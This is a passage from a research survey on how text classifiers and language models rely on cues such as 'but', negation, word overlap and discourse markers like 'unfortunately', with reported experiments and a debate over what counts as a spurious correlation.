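A classifier that relies on a marker has less evidence when the marker is missing, but it has evidence for the wrong answer when the marker appears with a different label. Some favourable reviews open with "unfortunately", such as one from a customer who regretted waiting a year to buy a speaker. On these reviews, a classifier that relied only on that word would always be wrong, whereas random guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy well below chance therefore suggests that something in the text is misleading the model, though a model that gives every example the same answer can also score below chance.

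### "But" and the clause after it

"But" shows which of two opinions matters more to the writer, though not whether the review is favourable. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) gives the example "you can taste it, but there's no fizz", in which the writer concedes a merit and then gives the verdict. Swapping the clauses ("there's no fizz, but you can taste it") turns the complaint into faint praise. Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words must give them the same label.

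In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) turned this observation into a rule that the sentiment of a sentence of the form "A but B" should match that of B. They added the rule to a convolutional neural network (CNN), a model that detects short patterns of words, and tested it on SST-2, CR and MR (a set of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews). About 15% of the sentences in each dataset contain "but".

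They used the rule in two ways. In projection, a program corrects the answers of the trained network, which estimates the probability of positive sentiment for the whole sentence and then separately for clause B. If *b* is the estimate for clause B, their formula amounts to multiplying the odds that the whole sentence is positive by

exp(6 × (*b* − 0.5))

Suppose the network gives the fizz sentence a 70% chance of being positive, but gives the clause "there's no fizz" only 10%. The rule multiplies the sentence's odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 by exp(−2.4) = 0.09, which lowers the probability of "positive" to about 17%. In distillation, the network is trained to imitate these corrected answers as well as the true labels, in the hope that it will apply the rule without help.

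On SST-2, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.8% with distillation and to 89.3% with both. The gains on MR and CR were one point or less.

Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, suspected that Hu and colleagues' results were partly due to luck. When they trained the plain CNN 100 times on SST-2's full sentences, changing only the random seed, its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%. They then ran Hu and colleagues' code 100 times for each setting.

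| Method | Accuracy in the 2016 paper | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distillation | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Projection | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Both | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Distillation added only 0.3 points on average, though it had seemed the more useful method. Projection added 1.07 points, all from a 9.31-point gain on the 210 "A but B" sentences in the 1,821-sentence test set.

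The plain CNN got about 89% of the other sentences right, eight points more than on the "but" sentences. It probably made too little use of "but", and so gave praise before the word as much weight as a complaint after it.

A better language model reduced the problem without an explicit rule. Krishna and colleagues gave the CNN word representations from ELMo, a pretrained model that represents each word according to its context. This raised accuracy on "but" sentences from 78.7% to 86.5% with training on full sentences only. Projection added another 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They found that ELMo represents words in the same clause, whether A or B, as similar to each other, and they conclude that it learns the rule implicitly. They did not remove or move "but", so the experiment does not show how much of the gain depends on that word.

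The rule is also less reliable than the fizz example suggests. Nine crowd workers rated the "but" and negation sentences in the test set as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). "Flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" averaged 0.56, nearly neutral, but SST-2 allows only positive or negative labels. When Krishna and colleagues removed the sentences with mixed ratings, the gain from projection shrank, and on the clearest sentences projection lowered accuracy. So part of the rule's apparent benefit came from sentences with debatable labels.

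Clause B also carried most of the information in later work. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reports that a sentiment model had 84.63% accuracy on 410 contrastive "but" sentences and 84.39% on clause B alone, a difference of one sentence. Clause A therefore barely improved accuracy, though the model might still have used it.

"But" also changes a language model's predictions about what comes next. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023), models predicted the sentiment of a sentence from its beginning, and their predictions often reversed at "but". For instance, after "Some days are really hard, but", they predicted rising determination. None of these experiments measured the accuracy of a current large language model on "A but B" sentences.

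### Negation and word overlap in NLI

The best-known tests of misleading cues in natural language inference date from 2018 and 2019. The models that failed them are obsolete, but researchers still use the test items.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 mistakes that the best sentence encoder at the time made on MNLI. They attributed 29% to word overlap between the two sentences and 13% to strong negation words, such as "no", which led the model to predict "contradiction".

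To test these causes on a larger scale, they added a tautology, a statement that is always true, to every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. A tautology doesn't change whether the premise entails, contradicts or is neutral toward the hypothesis, so the correct label stays the same. For the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", the new hypothesis was "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". A second version, ending in "and true is true", was the word-overlap test. The table gives the accuracy of three of their six systems on the matched genres, where guessing would score 33%.

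| System | Original | "and true is true" added | "and false is not true" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sentence encoder | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Bag of word vectors | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 |

For most systems, the larger part of the drop on the negation test occurs without "not", although the test is often cited as evidence that models rely on that word. The best encoder lost 27 points with the ending "and true is true" and another 8 with the version containing "not". Across all six systems, that extra loss was between 3 and 10 points. Much of the drop probably came from the odd ending itself, which adds words not in the premise and so reduces the overlap. Three human annotators did far better, agreeing with the original label on 91% of the "true is true" items. Naik and colleagues don't report human agreement for the negation items.

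McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS dataset to test whether models answer "entailment" when a hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and targets three heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer".
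- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" and "The senators contacted the artists".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited".

Models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS, and BERT still does with ordinary training. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, it scored 84.6% on MNLI but 52.4% on HANS, with only 9.5% on the lexical-overlap items where the correct answer is non-entailment. Training usually takes three passes through MNLI, but *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that more than ten passes improve the HANS score significantly.

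Larger models do much better. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models on 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4 recognised 100% of the non-entailed items for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequence and 80.0% for constituent.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a similar effect of size in a test of small decision models. Two models with fewer than a billion parameters got 14 and 18 of the 86 non-entailed constituent items right, although they did well on the other two heuristics. Every model with at least 3 billion parameters got between 63 and 82 right.

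In 2024, Yuan and colleagues added one of six endings, such as "and green is not red", to MNLI hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The model answered "contradiction" more often, as it would if it associated negation with that label. But repeating phrases such as "red is red", with no negation, also lowered its accuracy, to 67.4%. Two of the six endings, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", are not strictly tautologies, so a careful reader could reasonably answer "neutral".

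More recent evidence suggests that some language models represent the meaning of a negation and not just the word. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) locates an internal state in two small models, Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-8B, that tracks whether a statement is affirmed or denied. Although the paper identifies this state using only sentences with "did not", copying it from one input to another also had the expected effect for other forms, including "failed to", which contains no negation word and would be missed by a detector for "not".

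None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2024. GPT-4's result on negation may not hold for these newer models.

### Cues that a model learns from its prompt

In the experiments on BERT, the model learns a cue from thousands of training examples. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted cues in the training data to show how heavily a model can rely on them. On an emotion dataset, BERT was 91.4% accurate when a planted word appeared with the same label as in training, and 20.3% accurate when the label changed. When the cue was a set of synonyms, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 50.2%.

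A large language model can pick up a pairing between a marker and a label from its prompt, without any change to its parameters. With in-context learning, or few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few labelled reviews followed by an unlabelled one, and the model continues the text with a label. It can use anything that the examples with the same label have in common. If every negative example opens with "unfortunately" and no positive one does, the examples fit both a rule based on the review's opinion and a rule based on whether it opens with that word.

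Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models rely on a trigger or on the content of a review. In prompts with four labelled examples, they added a trigger, either a common word such as "water" or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of the examples with one label. They then added the same trigger to test reviews whose correct label was the other one. A model that used only the content of the reviews would lose almost no accuracy. The table gives ordinary accuracy and the loss in percentage points for four sizes of OPT, an open language model.

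| Model | SST-2 accuracy | Loss, word | Loss, sentence | CR accuracy | Loss, word | Loss, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 90.1 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 92.3 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

Two controls make it likely that the pairing caused the losses. Accuracy changed by less than 7 points when only the prompt contained triggers, and by less than 4 when only the test reviews did. The pairing affected predictions even when only one of eight examples contained the trigger. Adding more examples to the prompt reduced the loss, but choosing better examples did not.

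Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. The largest OPT model lost the most on both datasets when the trigger was the word. When the trigger was the sentence, it lost the least on CR, 34.6 points against 49 or more for the smaller models. All of these models are also very small by current standards.

Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested more natural prompts, without planted triggers. They compared a plain question, a question preceded by three random MNLI examples, an instruction to reason step by step (chain of thought), and the examples and instruction combined. The table shows the percentage of non-entailed constituent items in HANS that each model recognised as non-entailed.

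| Model | Plain question | With examples | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.3 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 47.2 | 30.4 | 58.9 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 48.0 | 58.4 | 32.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 25.4 | 33.1 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 0.8 | 12.1 | 41.7 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 34.9 | 1.6 | 25.3 | 38.4 |

Examples lowered the score of four of the seven models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples. LLaMA2-Chat-70B may simply have started answering "entailment" every time, since with examples it also got 99.6% of the entailed items right. Because every HANS item has high word overlap, the score cannot show whether a model relies on overlap or generally prefers one answer.

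Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and the smaller LLaMA2 models, but not the other three models. The larger LLaMA2 models did worse than the smaller ones when the prompt included examples, but the 70-billion-parameter version did best of them when given only the question. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, was least misled by the overlap cue under every kind of prompt.

Newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, still pick up patterns from their prompts. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on SST-2 fell sharply as the researchers mislabelled more of the examples in its prompt. This is not quite a shortcut, because a user who labels a positive review "negative" may want the model to follow that labelling.

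A cue with no meaning makes a cleaner test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) put a black square next to the right answer in each example question, then next to a possibly wrong answer in the final question, and measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged the square's influence. The rate was 35% for a Gemini reasoning model, 25% for DeepSeek's and 17% for Qwen's, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest rate among the non-reasoning models. These figures show that a chain of thought is an unreliable record of the cues behind an answer, but they do not measure how often the models resisted the square.

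Other experiments with reasoning models have mixed results on whether more reasoning helps. The tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) include predicting grades from data with misleading features. Without examples in the prompt, Claude models did worse the longer they reasoned, while OpenAI's o4-mini stayed stable. Adding examples removed the decline for the Claude models and for o3, but not for o3-mini. Prompt examples can therefore show a model which features matter, but they can also mislead it.

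*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) tested phrases that sound like reasoning, such as "wait", as cues. Models chose between answers, and the wrong one always came second. The phrases lowered accuracy for nearly all models on questions about which answer people prefer, and reasoning models were on average less robust than ordinary ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.79 to 0.65 on these questions, though it remained accurate on factual ones.

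### Sentence structure as a cue

A model can also associate a subject area with a type of sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on statements that link two entities, such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own template, with its own sequence of parts of speech. A statement about a country, for example, might say that one entity "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. All the templates expressed the same neutral link, so a model that used only the meaning should do equally well when a country question is written in the template for film genres.

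| Model | Template from the same area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct, 1B | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct, 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct, 13B | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The cue in this study is sentence structure, not a discourse marker. But the study shows that a language model can learn a cue that isn't tied to any single word, and that a model with 13 billion parameters is as vulnerable as one with a billion.

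Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. On tweets labelled for sentiment, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 with reworded templates from the same area and 0.36 with those from another. This gap is harder to interpret because, for these models, a template counted as "same area" if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as "another area" if it had not. A model that gets a template wrong will probably also get a reworded version wrong, whatever caused the first error. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

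### How much of this concerns discourse markers

Most of these experiments concern negation, word overlap or planted triggers, not discourse markers. The exceptions are the work on "but", the HANS items that depend on a connective such as "unless", and arguably the work on the phrase "wait". None of them reversed the usual label of "unfortunately", "in contrast" or "similarly", the markers that DiscSense made well known.

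*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) contains the most direct test of connectives. Two language models had to fill the gap in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" with either "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the correct answer, and the correct answer for each connective also depends on what comes before it.

| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
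|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able | unable |
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

A model that had learned only to pair "so" with "able" and "yet" with "unable" would get both answers in the middle row wrong. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral (7 billion) had 0.80. These scores combine all types of first clause and come from only 30 test samples, so they cannot by themselves rule out that the models rely on this pairing.

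An analysis of which words influenced Llama 3's answers gives better evidence. "So" pushed the model towards "able" after a positive verb and towards "unable" after a negative one, and "yet" did the reverse. The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at the connective with the state from a matching sentence that had the other connective. Doing this in the early and middle layers switched the answer. Llama 3 therefore relies on "so" and "yet", but it combines them with the rest of the sentence, as a reader would.

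The example prompt that Bhattacharyya and Wein print contains four solved sentences, in which "so" always goes with "able" and "yet" with "unable". These examples support the simple pairing that the negative verbs are meant to expose. The models did best with no examples, possibly because the examples taught them that pairing, but the researchers did not test this. One way to test it would be to include a sentence about a rule-breaker among the solved examples.

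## Whether a meaningful marker is a spurious cue

"Unfortunately" usually introduces a complaint, though some favourable reviews contain it too. "Pizza" can predict the label of a restaurant review just as well if the reviewers happen to like pizza, even though it expresses no opinion. Researchers disagree about whether to count both associations, only one, or neither as mistakes when a model learns them.

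Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "spurious" in different senses. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it arises by chance or from a common cause, and neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 used a causal definition. More often, researchers objected that a correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80) or was not one that a person would use (53). "Unfortunately" is relevant to sentiment, harmless and used by human readers as a cue, so only the first of these objections might apply to it, though some NLP researchers object to it on other grounds.

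### No single word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature of the input carries information about the label:

P(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 1/*K*, for every feature *x*ᵢ and every label *y*

Here *K* is the number of labels, and *x*ᵢ usually means that a particular word is present. With two labels, half of the reviews that contain "unfortunately" would have to be positive, and so would half of those that contain "excellent", "broken" or any other word.

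They argue that understanding language is a task of this kind, because a sentence's meaning comes from combining many pieces that each reveal little about the whole. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain the word are positive, but a competent speaker would not judge a review from that word alone. In their view, a model that relies on how often people use the word when they like a film has learned about reviewers, not about how words form meanings. They conclude that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious in a language-understanding task, even those that make obvious sense.

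The claim concerns what a test of understanding should look like. Gardner and colleagues accept that real reviews do not satisfy the condition, and their rejection-sampling model describes how a collected dataset comes to violate it. They also accept that what counts as a "simple" feature is somewhat arbitrary. Words are a natural choice, but one could apply the same condition to word pairs or sentence length.

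### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats very different correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label. One can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the label positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

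He separates two properties that are conflated when a feature is called "spurious". A feature is *informative* if knowing it changes the probability of the label, which anyone can check by counting. The label is *invariant* to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label. Counting cannot establish invariance, because that requires a view about what causes the label.

To show that the properties don't always occur together, Eisenstein builds a toy language in which every sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a verb ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. A small grammar produces the sentences with adjustable probabilities.

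Suppose that reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi, and that α is the strength of this tendency. In the simplest version, (1 + α)/2 of pizza reviews are positive, which is 80% when α = 0.6. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza is delicious" still leaves a positive review, so the word "pizza" helps predict the label even though swapping it doesn't change the label. Eisenstein regards this as the classic spurious correlation, and a model that has learned it will do badly in a town where people prefer sushi.

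Now set α to zero, so that the subject carries no information. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews that use the plain verb ("is delicious") and β₋ the share of negative reviews that do ("is disappointing"). The rest use "isn't". People probably write "isn't delicious" more often than "isn't disappointing", so take β₊ = 0.95 and β₋ = 0.70. Out of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, "delicious" appears in 95 positive and 30 negative ones, so 76% of the reviews containing it are positive. "Isn't" appears in 5 positive and 30 negative ones, so 14% of the reviews containing it are positive. Both words are informative even though no annotator took a shortcut.

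The verb carries no information only if β₊ equals β₋, and the adjective carries none only if β₊ equals 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ and β₋ each equal one half, so that people write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious". A larger grammar adds more such conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that real text will almost never satisfy all of them.

Even in the perfectly balanced case, swapping "is" for "isn't" reverses the label every time, so the label can depend completely on a word that is uninformative on its own. A word can also be informative when the label is invariant to it, and Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words of this second kind. Finding them requires knowing the task, for example that an actor's name should not affect the sentiment of a film review.

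"Unfortunately" is hard to classify as meaningful or spurious because its contribution depends on the sentence. Deleting it from "Unfortunately, the hinge broke after a week" still leaves a complaint. Deleting it from "Unfortunately, the case is black" leaves a plain description, because only the marker conveyed that the customer minded. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis is more clearly meaningful. Given the premise "The shop closed at noon", the hypothesis "The shop did not close at noon" is a contradiction, but removing the negation makes it an entailment.

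Invariance also does not explain why researchers worry about "not" but not about "delicious". In the toy language, the label depends on both the verb and the adjective, and Eisenstein acknowledges that neither of his two properties separates them. He suggests that one might prefer each word to be directly relevant to only a few tasks, which would let "delicious" predict sentiment but stop "not" from predicting the label in every task.

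### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a finer measure. They borrow two quantities from the study of causes and apply them to a word and a label *y*:

- Probability of necessity (PN): among texts that contain the word and have label *y*, the probability that the label would change if another word took its place.
- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among texts that lack the word and have a different label, the probability that inserting the word would produce *y*.

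The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both averages over contexts, and Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. A film title such as "Titanic" has a low PN and a low PS for sentiment, so a model should ignore it. Negation in natural language inference has a high PN and a low PS, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. Both features are spurious by this definition, but only the film title is irrelevant to the label.

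The invented examples below show what each quantity picks up. For NLI, the premise is again "The shop closed at noon".

| Text | Edit | Label before and after | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfortunately, the hinge broke after a week." | delete "unfortunately" | negative, negative | lowers PN |
| "Unfortunately, the case is black." | delete "unfortunately" | negative, no clear opinion | raises PN |
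| "The battery lasts two days." | add "unfortunately" | positive, negative | raises PS |
| "I waited a year to buy this speaker, and I have used it every day since." | add "unfortunately" | positive, positive | lowers PS |
| "The shop did not close at noon." | delete "not" | contradiction, entailment | raises PN |
| "The shop closed at noon." | add "not" | entailment, contradiction | raises PS |
| "The owner felt ill." | add "not" | neutral, neutral | lowers PS |

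One can estimate the averages for "not" without an experiment. If the negation denies the whole hypothesis, deleting it from a contradiction always yields an entailment, so PN is close to 1. Adding it turns an entailment into a contradiction but leaves a neutral hypothesis neutral, so PS is about one half if the two are equally common. That is "low" only in that it is well short of 1. Joshi and colleagues also give an exception. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis has her angrily remark "This will not work!", the anger contradicts the premise, so deleting "not" doesn't change the label.

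The averages for "unfortunately" depend on how many reviews resemble the hinge and how many resemble the black case. No one has measured this, but most complaints would probably still be complaints without the word, which would give it a low PN. That would place it near "Titanic", which seems wrong for a word that expresses regret. This happens because PN is low for any word whose information the text repeats elsewhere. In "the acting is terrible and the script is dreadful", neither adjective is necessary, because the other would be enough. A low PN can therefore mean that a word is either redundant or irrelevant.

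Joshi and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Taken strictly, their definition makes nearly every word spurious, because some context can always override a word's effect. They therefore suggest treating words with a high PS as non-spurious in practice. Estimating PN and PS also requires people to judge edited texts. The choice of replacement matters too, because substituting "luckily" for a marker, as in "Luckily, the hinge broke after a week," is a different test from deleting the marker.

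How to test a model depends on whether a word is necessary or irrelevant to the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes *invariance tests*, which change something that should not affect the label, and *sensitivity tests*, which make a minimal change that should reverse it. Deleting "unfortunately" from the hinge review is an invariance test, while deleting "not" from a contradiction is a sensitivity test, which a model fails if it keeps its answer.

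To test whether a model treats a necessary word as sufficient, researchers need examples with the same word and different labels, and such examples always differ in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap. They tested RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. It got 56.2% right on HANS, but 93.6% on pairs from MNLI's development set in which the premise contained over 80% of the hypothesis's words. HANS also requires understanding passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in those MNLI pairs. A low score on favourable reviews that open with "unfortunately" might similarly reflect trouble with long or ironic sentences.

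### Evidence that markers carry usable information

Several experiments show that models can learn something about meaning from markers. Ein-Dor and colleagues used markers to label training data for sentiment analysis. Three annotators reviewed a list of 173 markers and all agreed that 11 of them usually open a positive or a negative sentence. A program then found 1,876,614 sentences in newspapers and journals that began with one of the 11, labeled each one with its marker's sentiment, and deleted the marker. The researchers trained a standard BERT and a tiny version of it on these sentences.

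They tested these models on product reviews, business reviews, film reviews and financial news, with between 0 and 1,024 labelled examples for further training. Both models beat their ordinary BERT counterparts on all four datasets, most clearly when there were few examples. On the financial news, the ordinary tiny BERT learned nothing from up to 256 examples, while the marker-trained one learned from 16. With full training sets, the advantage disappeared on the three review datasets. Using only 1% of the marker-labelled sentences, about 19,000, did not hurt performance.

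Deleting the markers left the models only the remaining words to learn from, as in Marcu and Echihabi's work on discourse relations. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these markers tend to agree with the sentiment of the rest of the sentence, but it does not show whether a classifier should rely on them when they are present.

How well the markers agree with sentiment also varies with the subject. Ein-Dor and colleagues took a version of their model that had seen no financial articles and trained it further on financial sentences labelled by the same 11 markers, and its accuracy on the financial news fell. They suggest that the markers are a noisier signal of sentiment in finance. Markers chosen for finance worked better, though some of them, such as a company's name followed by "CEO" at the start of a sentence, are not discourse markers in the usual sense.

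In *Discourse Marker Augmented Network with Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Inference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a sentence encoder on about 6.5 million pairs of sentence halves from unpublished novels. The encoder learned to predict which of eight markers, including "but", "because" and "so", had joined each pair. They then built it into a larger network that compares premise and hypothesis. This network scored 88.8% on SNLI and 78.9% on MNLI's matched test set, the best single-model results in their comparison.

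Without the marker-trained encoder, accuracy on the SNLI development set fell from 88.83% to 87.24%. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that markers are deeply connected with logical relations. But removing the encoder also removed everything it had learned from millions of sentences, and they did not test an encoder trained on the same text for another task. They also left out one marker at a time, which gives a little more evidence. Accuracy dropped most without "but", "because" and "although", especially on contradictions. "But" occurs in over half of the encoder's training pairs, so leaving it out also shrinks the data considerably. "Although" occurs in under 2%, so its effect is more likely to come from its meaning. Annotation artifacts also help accuracy on SNLI, and a gain of 1.6 points there does not show which kind of information the encoder supplied.

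*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested the meaning of connectives more directly, by asking language models what a connective implies about unfamiliar things. The words "wugs" and "daxes" in the sentences below are invented.

| Sentence | Are wugs leafy vegetables? |
|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | yes |
| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | no |
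| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | no |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | yes |

In these four sentences, the answer is "yes" half the time when "although" appears and half the time when "love" appears. The sentences satisfy the condition of Gardner and colleagues, yet changing either word reverses the answer, as in Eisenstein's balanced case. A model must combine the connective with the verb to get them right.

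The full dataset has 740 sentences covering 41 connectives, and each sentence appears in 12 prompts, for a total of 8,880 items. Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%. On connectives of concession such as "although", every model was at chance. On causal connectives, 13 of the 17 were at least five points above chance. On phrases such as "for example", which imply that one thing is a kind of another, most models were at chance, but a Qwen model tuned on a larger model's reasoning reached 82%. That model could write out its reasoning before answering, while the researchers read the other models' answers directly from word probabilities, so the comparison slightly favors it.

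Replacing the invented words with real ones, such as mangos and kale, raised the scores, and larger models then did better. The models had evidently used facts about fruit and vegetables to make up for poor handling of the connectives. This may also explain why Llama 3 handled "so" and "yet" well in Bhattacharyya and Wein's sentences, which involve familiar facts, such as that studying helps people pass exams.

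Some items could also be answered with a shortcut that ignores the connective. On questions about which of two events came first, always naming the event mentioned first would score 92.5% for connectives such as "then" and "afterwards", but only 56.4% for those such as "after" and "once". Brubaker and colleagues could not tell whether the models used this rule. The models they tested are also far weaker than the best current ones, which may not fail on "although".

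### Two purposes

If a shop wants to predict the scores of next month's reviews, and these will resemble last month's, it should use every word that helps, including "unfortunately". A model that ignored this marker could not tell that the customer with the black case was unhappy. Gardner and colleagues similarly call the association between "amazing" and praise useful for classifying film reviews. Even "pizza" is a good cue for a restaurant whose customers keep liking pizza. None of the three positions gives the shop a reason to discard a cue whose association will hold.

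A researcher who wants to measure understanding has a different problem, because a high score may come from words taken one at a time. The condition of Gardner and colleagues, that every word be equally common with each label, is useful here whatever one thinks of the word "spurious", because it prevents any single word from raising the score above chance. It does not guarantee a good test, since labels may still follow from combinations of words that have nothing to do with meaning, as in the code-word example of Feng and colleagues. According to Eisenstein's analysis, a researcher cannot expect to find a test that meets the condition in ordinary text and has to construct one. According to the analysis of Joshi and colleagues, the test should also include the same marker in different contexts, as the four sentences about wugs do.

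Many practical cases lie between these two. The shop may want to use its model on reviews from another country or of another kind of product. It then matters which associations will still hold in the new reviews, and the positions lead to different recommendations.

### Where the disagreement is real

Some of the dispute is only about the meaning of "spurious". Gardner and colleagues count "unfortunately" as spurious because it predicts the label on its own. Joshi and colleagues count it as spurious to the extent that adding it fails to make a review negative. Ravuru and Srivastava expected their test to find no reliance on evaluative words. They would presumably not call "unfortunately" spurious, because such words are what sentiment analysis measures. All of them could agree that the word is informative, that deleting it often changes nothing, and that some favourable reviews contain it.

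They do disagree about what a good model should answer when it sees only one word. Gardner and colleagues gave models a single word such as "nobody" and treated a shift towards one label as a sign of bias. Joshi and colleagues reply that a model's output should depend on a necessary word, and that this is a fault only when the model neglects the other words that matter. A model meant to classify ordinary reviews should lean towards "negative" when it sees only "unfortunately", but on a balanced test of understanding it should not lean either way. Whether a shift on a single word is a fault therefore depends on which task the model is meant to do.

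The other real disagreement is about which associations to worry about first. Gardner and colleagues give them all the same status, while Eisenstein expects those like "pizza" to break first when the data change, because how often people write about something varies more between domains than what words mean. An experiment could check this prediction by training a classifier on one kind of review, testing it on another and comparing its errors on the two kinds of word. The financial results of Ein-Dor and colleagues suggest that the comparison will be hard to interpret, because a stable meaning does not guarantee a stable association. "Unfortunately" presumably still expresses regret in a financial article, yet the 11 markers became a worse guide to sentiment there.

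## Reducing reliance on cues

Researchers can try to reduce a classifier's reliance on a cue by changing the training data, changing how the model learns from the data, or correcting the trained model's predictions. They have tested these methods on cues such as negation, word overlap and actors' names, but not on the discourse markers "unfortunately" or "in contrast". The likely effect on discourse markers can therefore only be inferred from how each method works.

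### Mirroring each example

The most direct way to make a cue useless is to pair it equally often with every label. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, did this for COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of commonsense reasoning with 500 training items and 500 test items. One item says that a woman hummed to herself and asks whether the cause was that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous. RoBERTa, trained on the two alternatives without the premise, chose correctly 59.6% of the time, so the alternatives must contain cues. The most widespread cue was the word "a", which appears in only one of the two alternatives in 21.2% of the training items. That alternative is correct 57.5% of the time.

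Five fluent English speakers wrote a second premise for every training item so that the wrong alternative became the right one. For example, the premise "The woman trembled" makes "she was nervous" the correct cause. Each alternative is now right once and wrong once, so the alternatives alone can't predict the answer. The mirrored ARCT test set needed only negated claims, but COPA needed 500 new sentences, and some of them are harder than the originals. By majority vote, crowd workers solved all of 100 original items and 97 of 100 mirrored ones, but they agreed with each other less on the mirrored items.

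The table gives accuracy (in percent) on the original test set. The "easy" items are the 190 that the model without premises solved in all three of its runs, and the "hard" items are the other 310.

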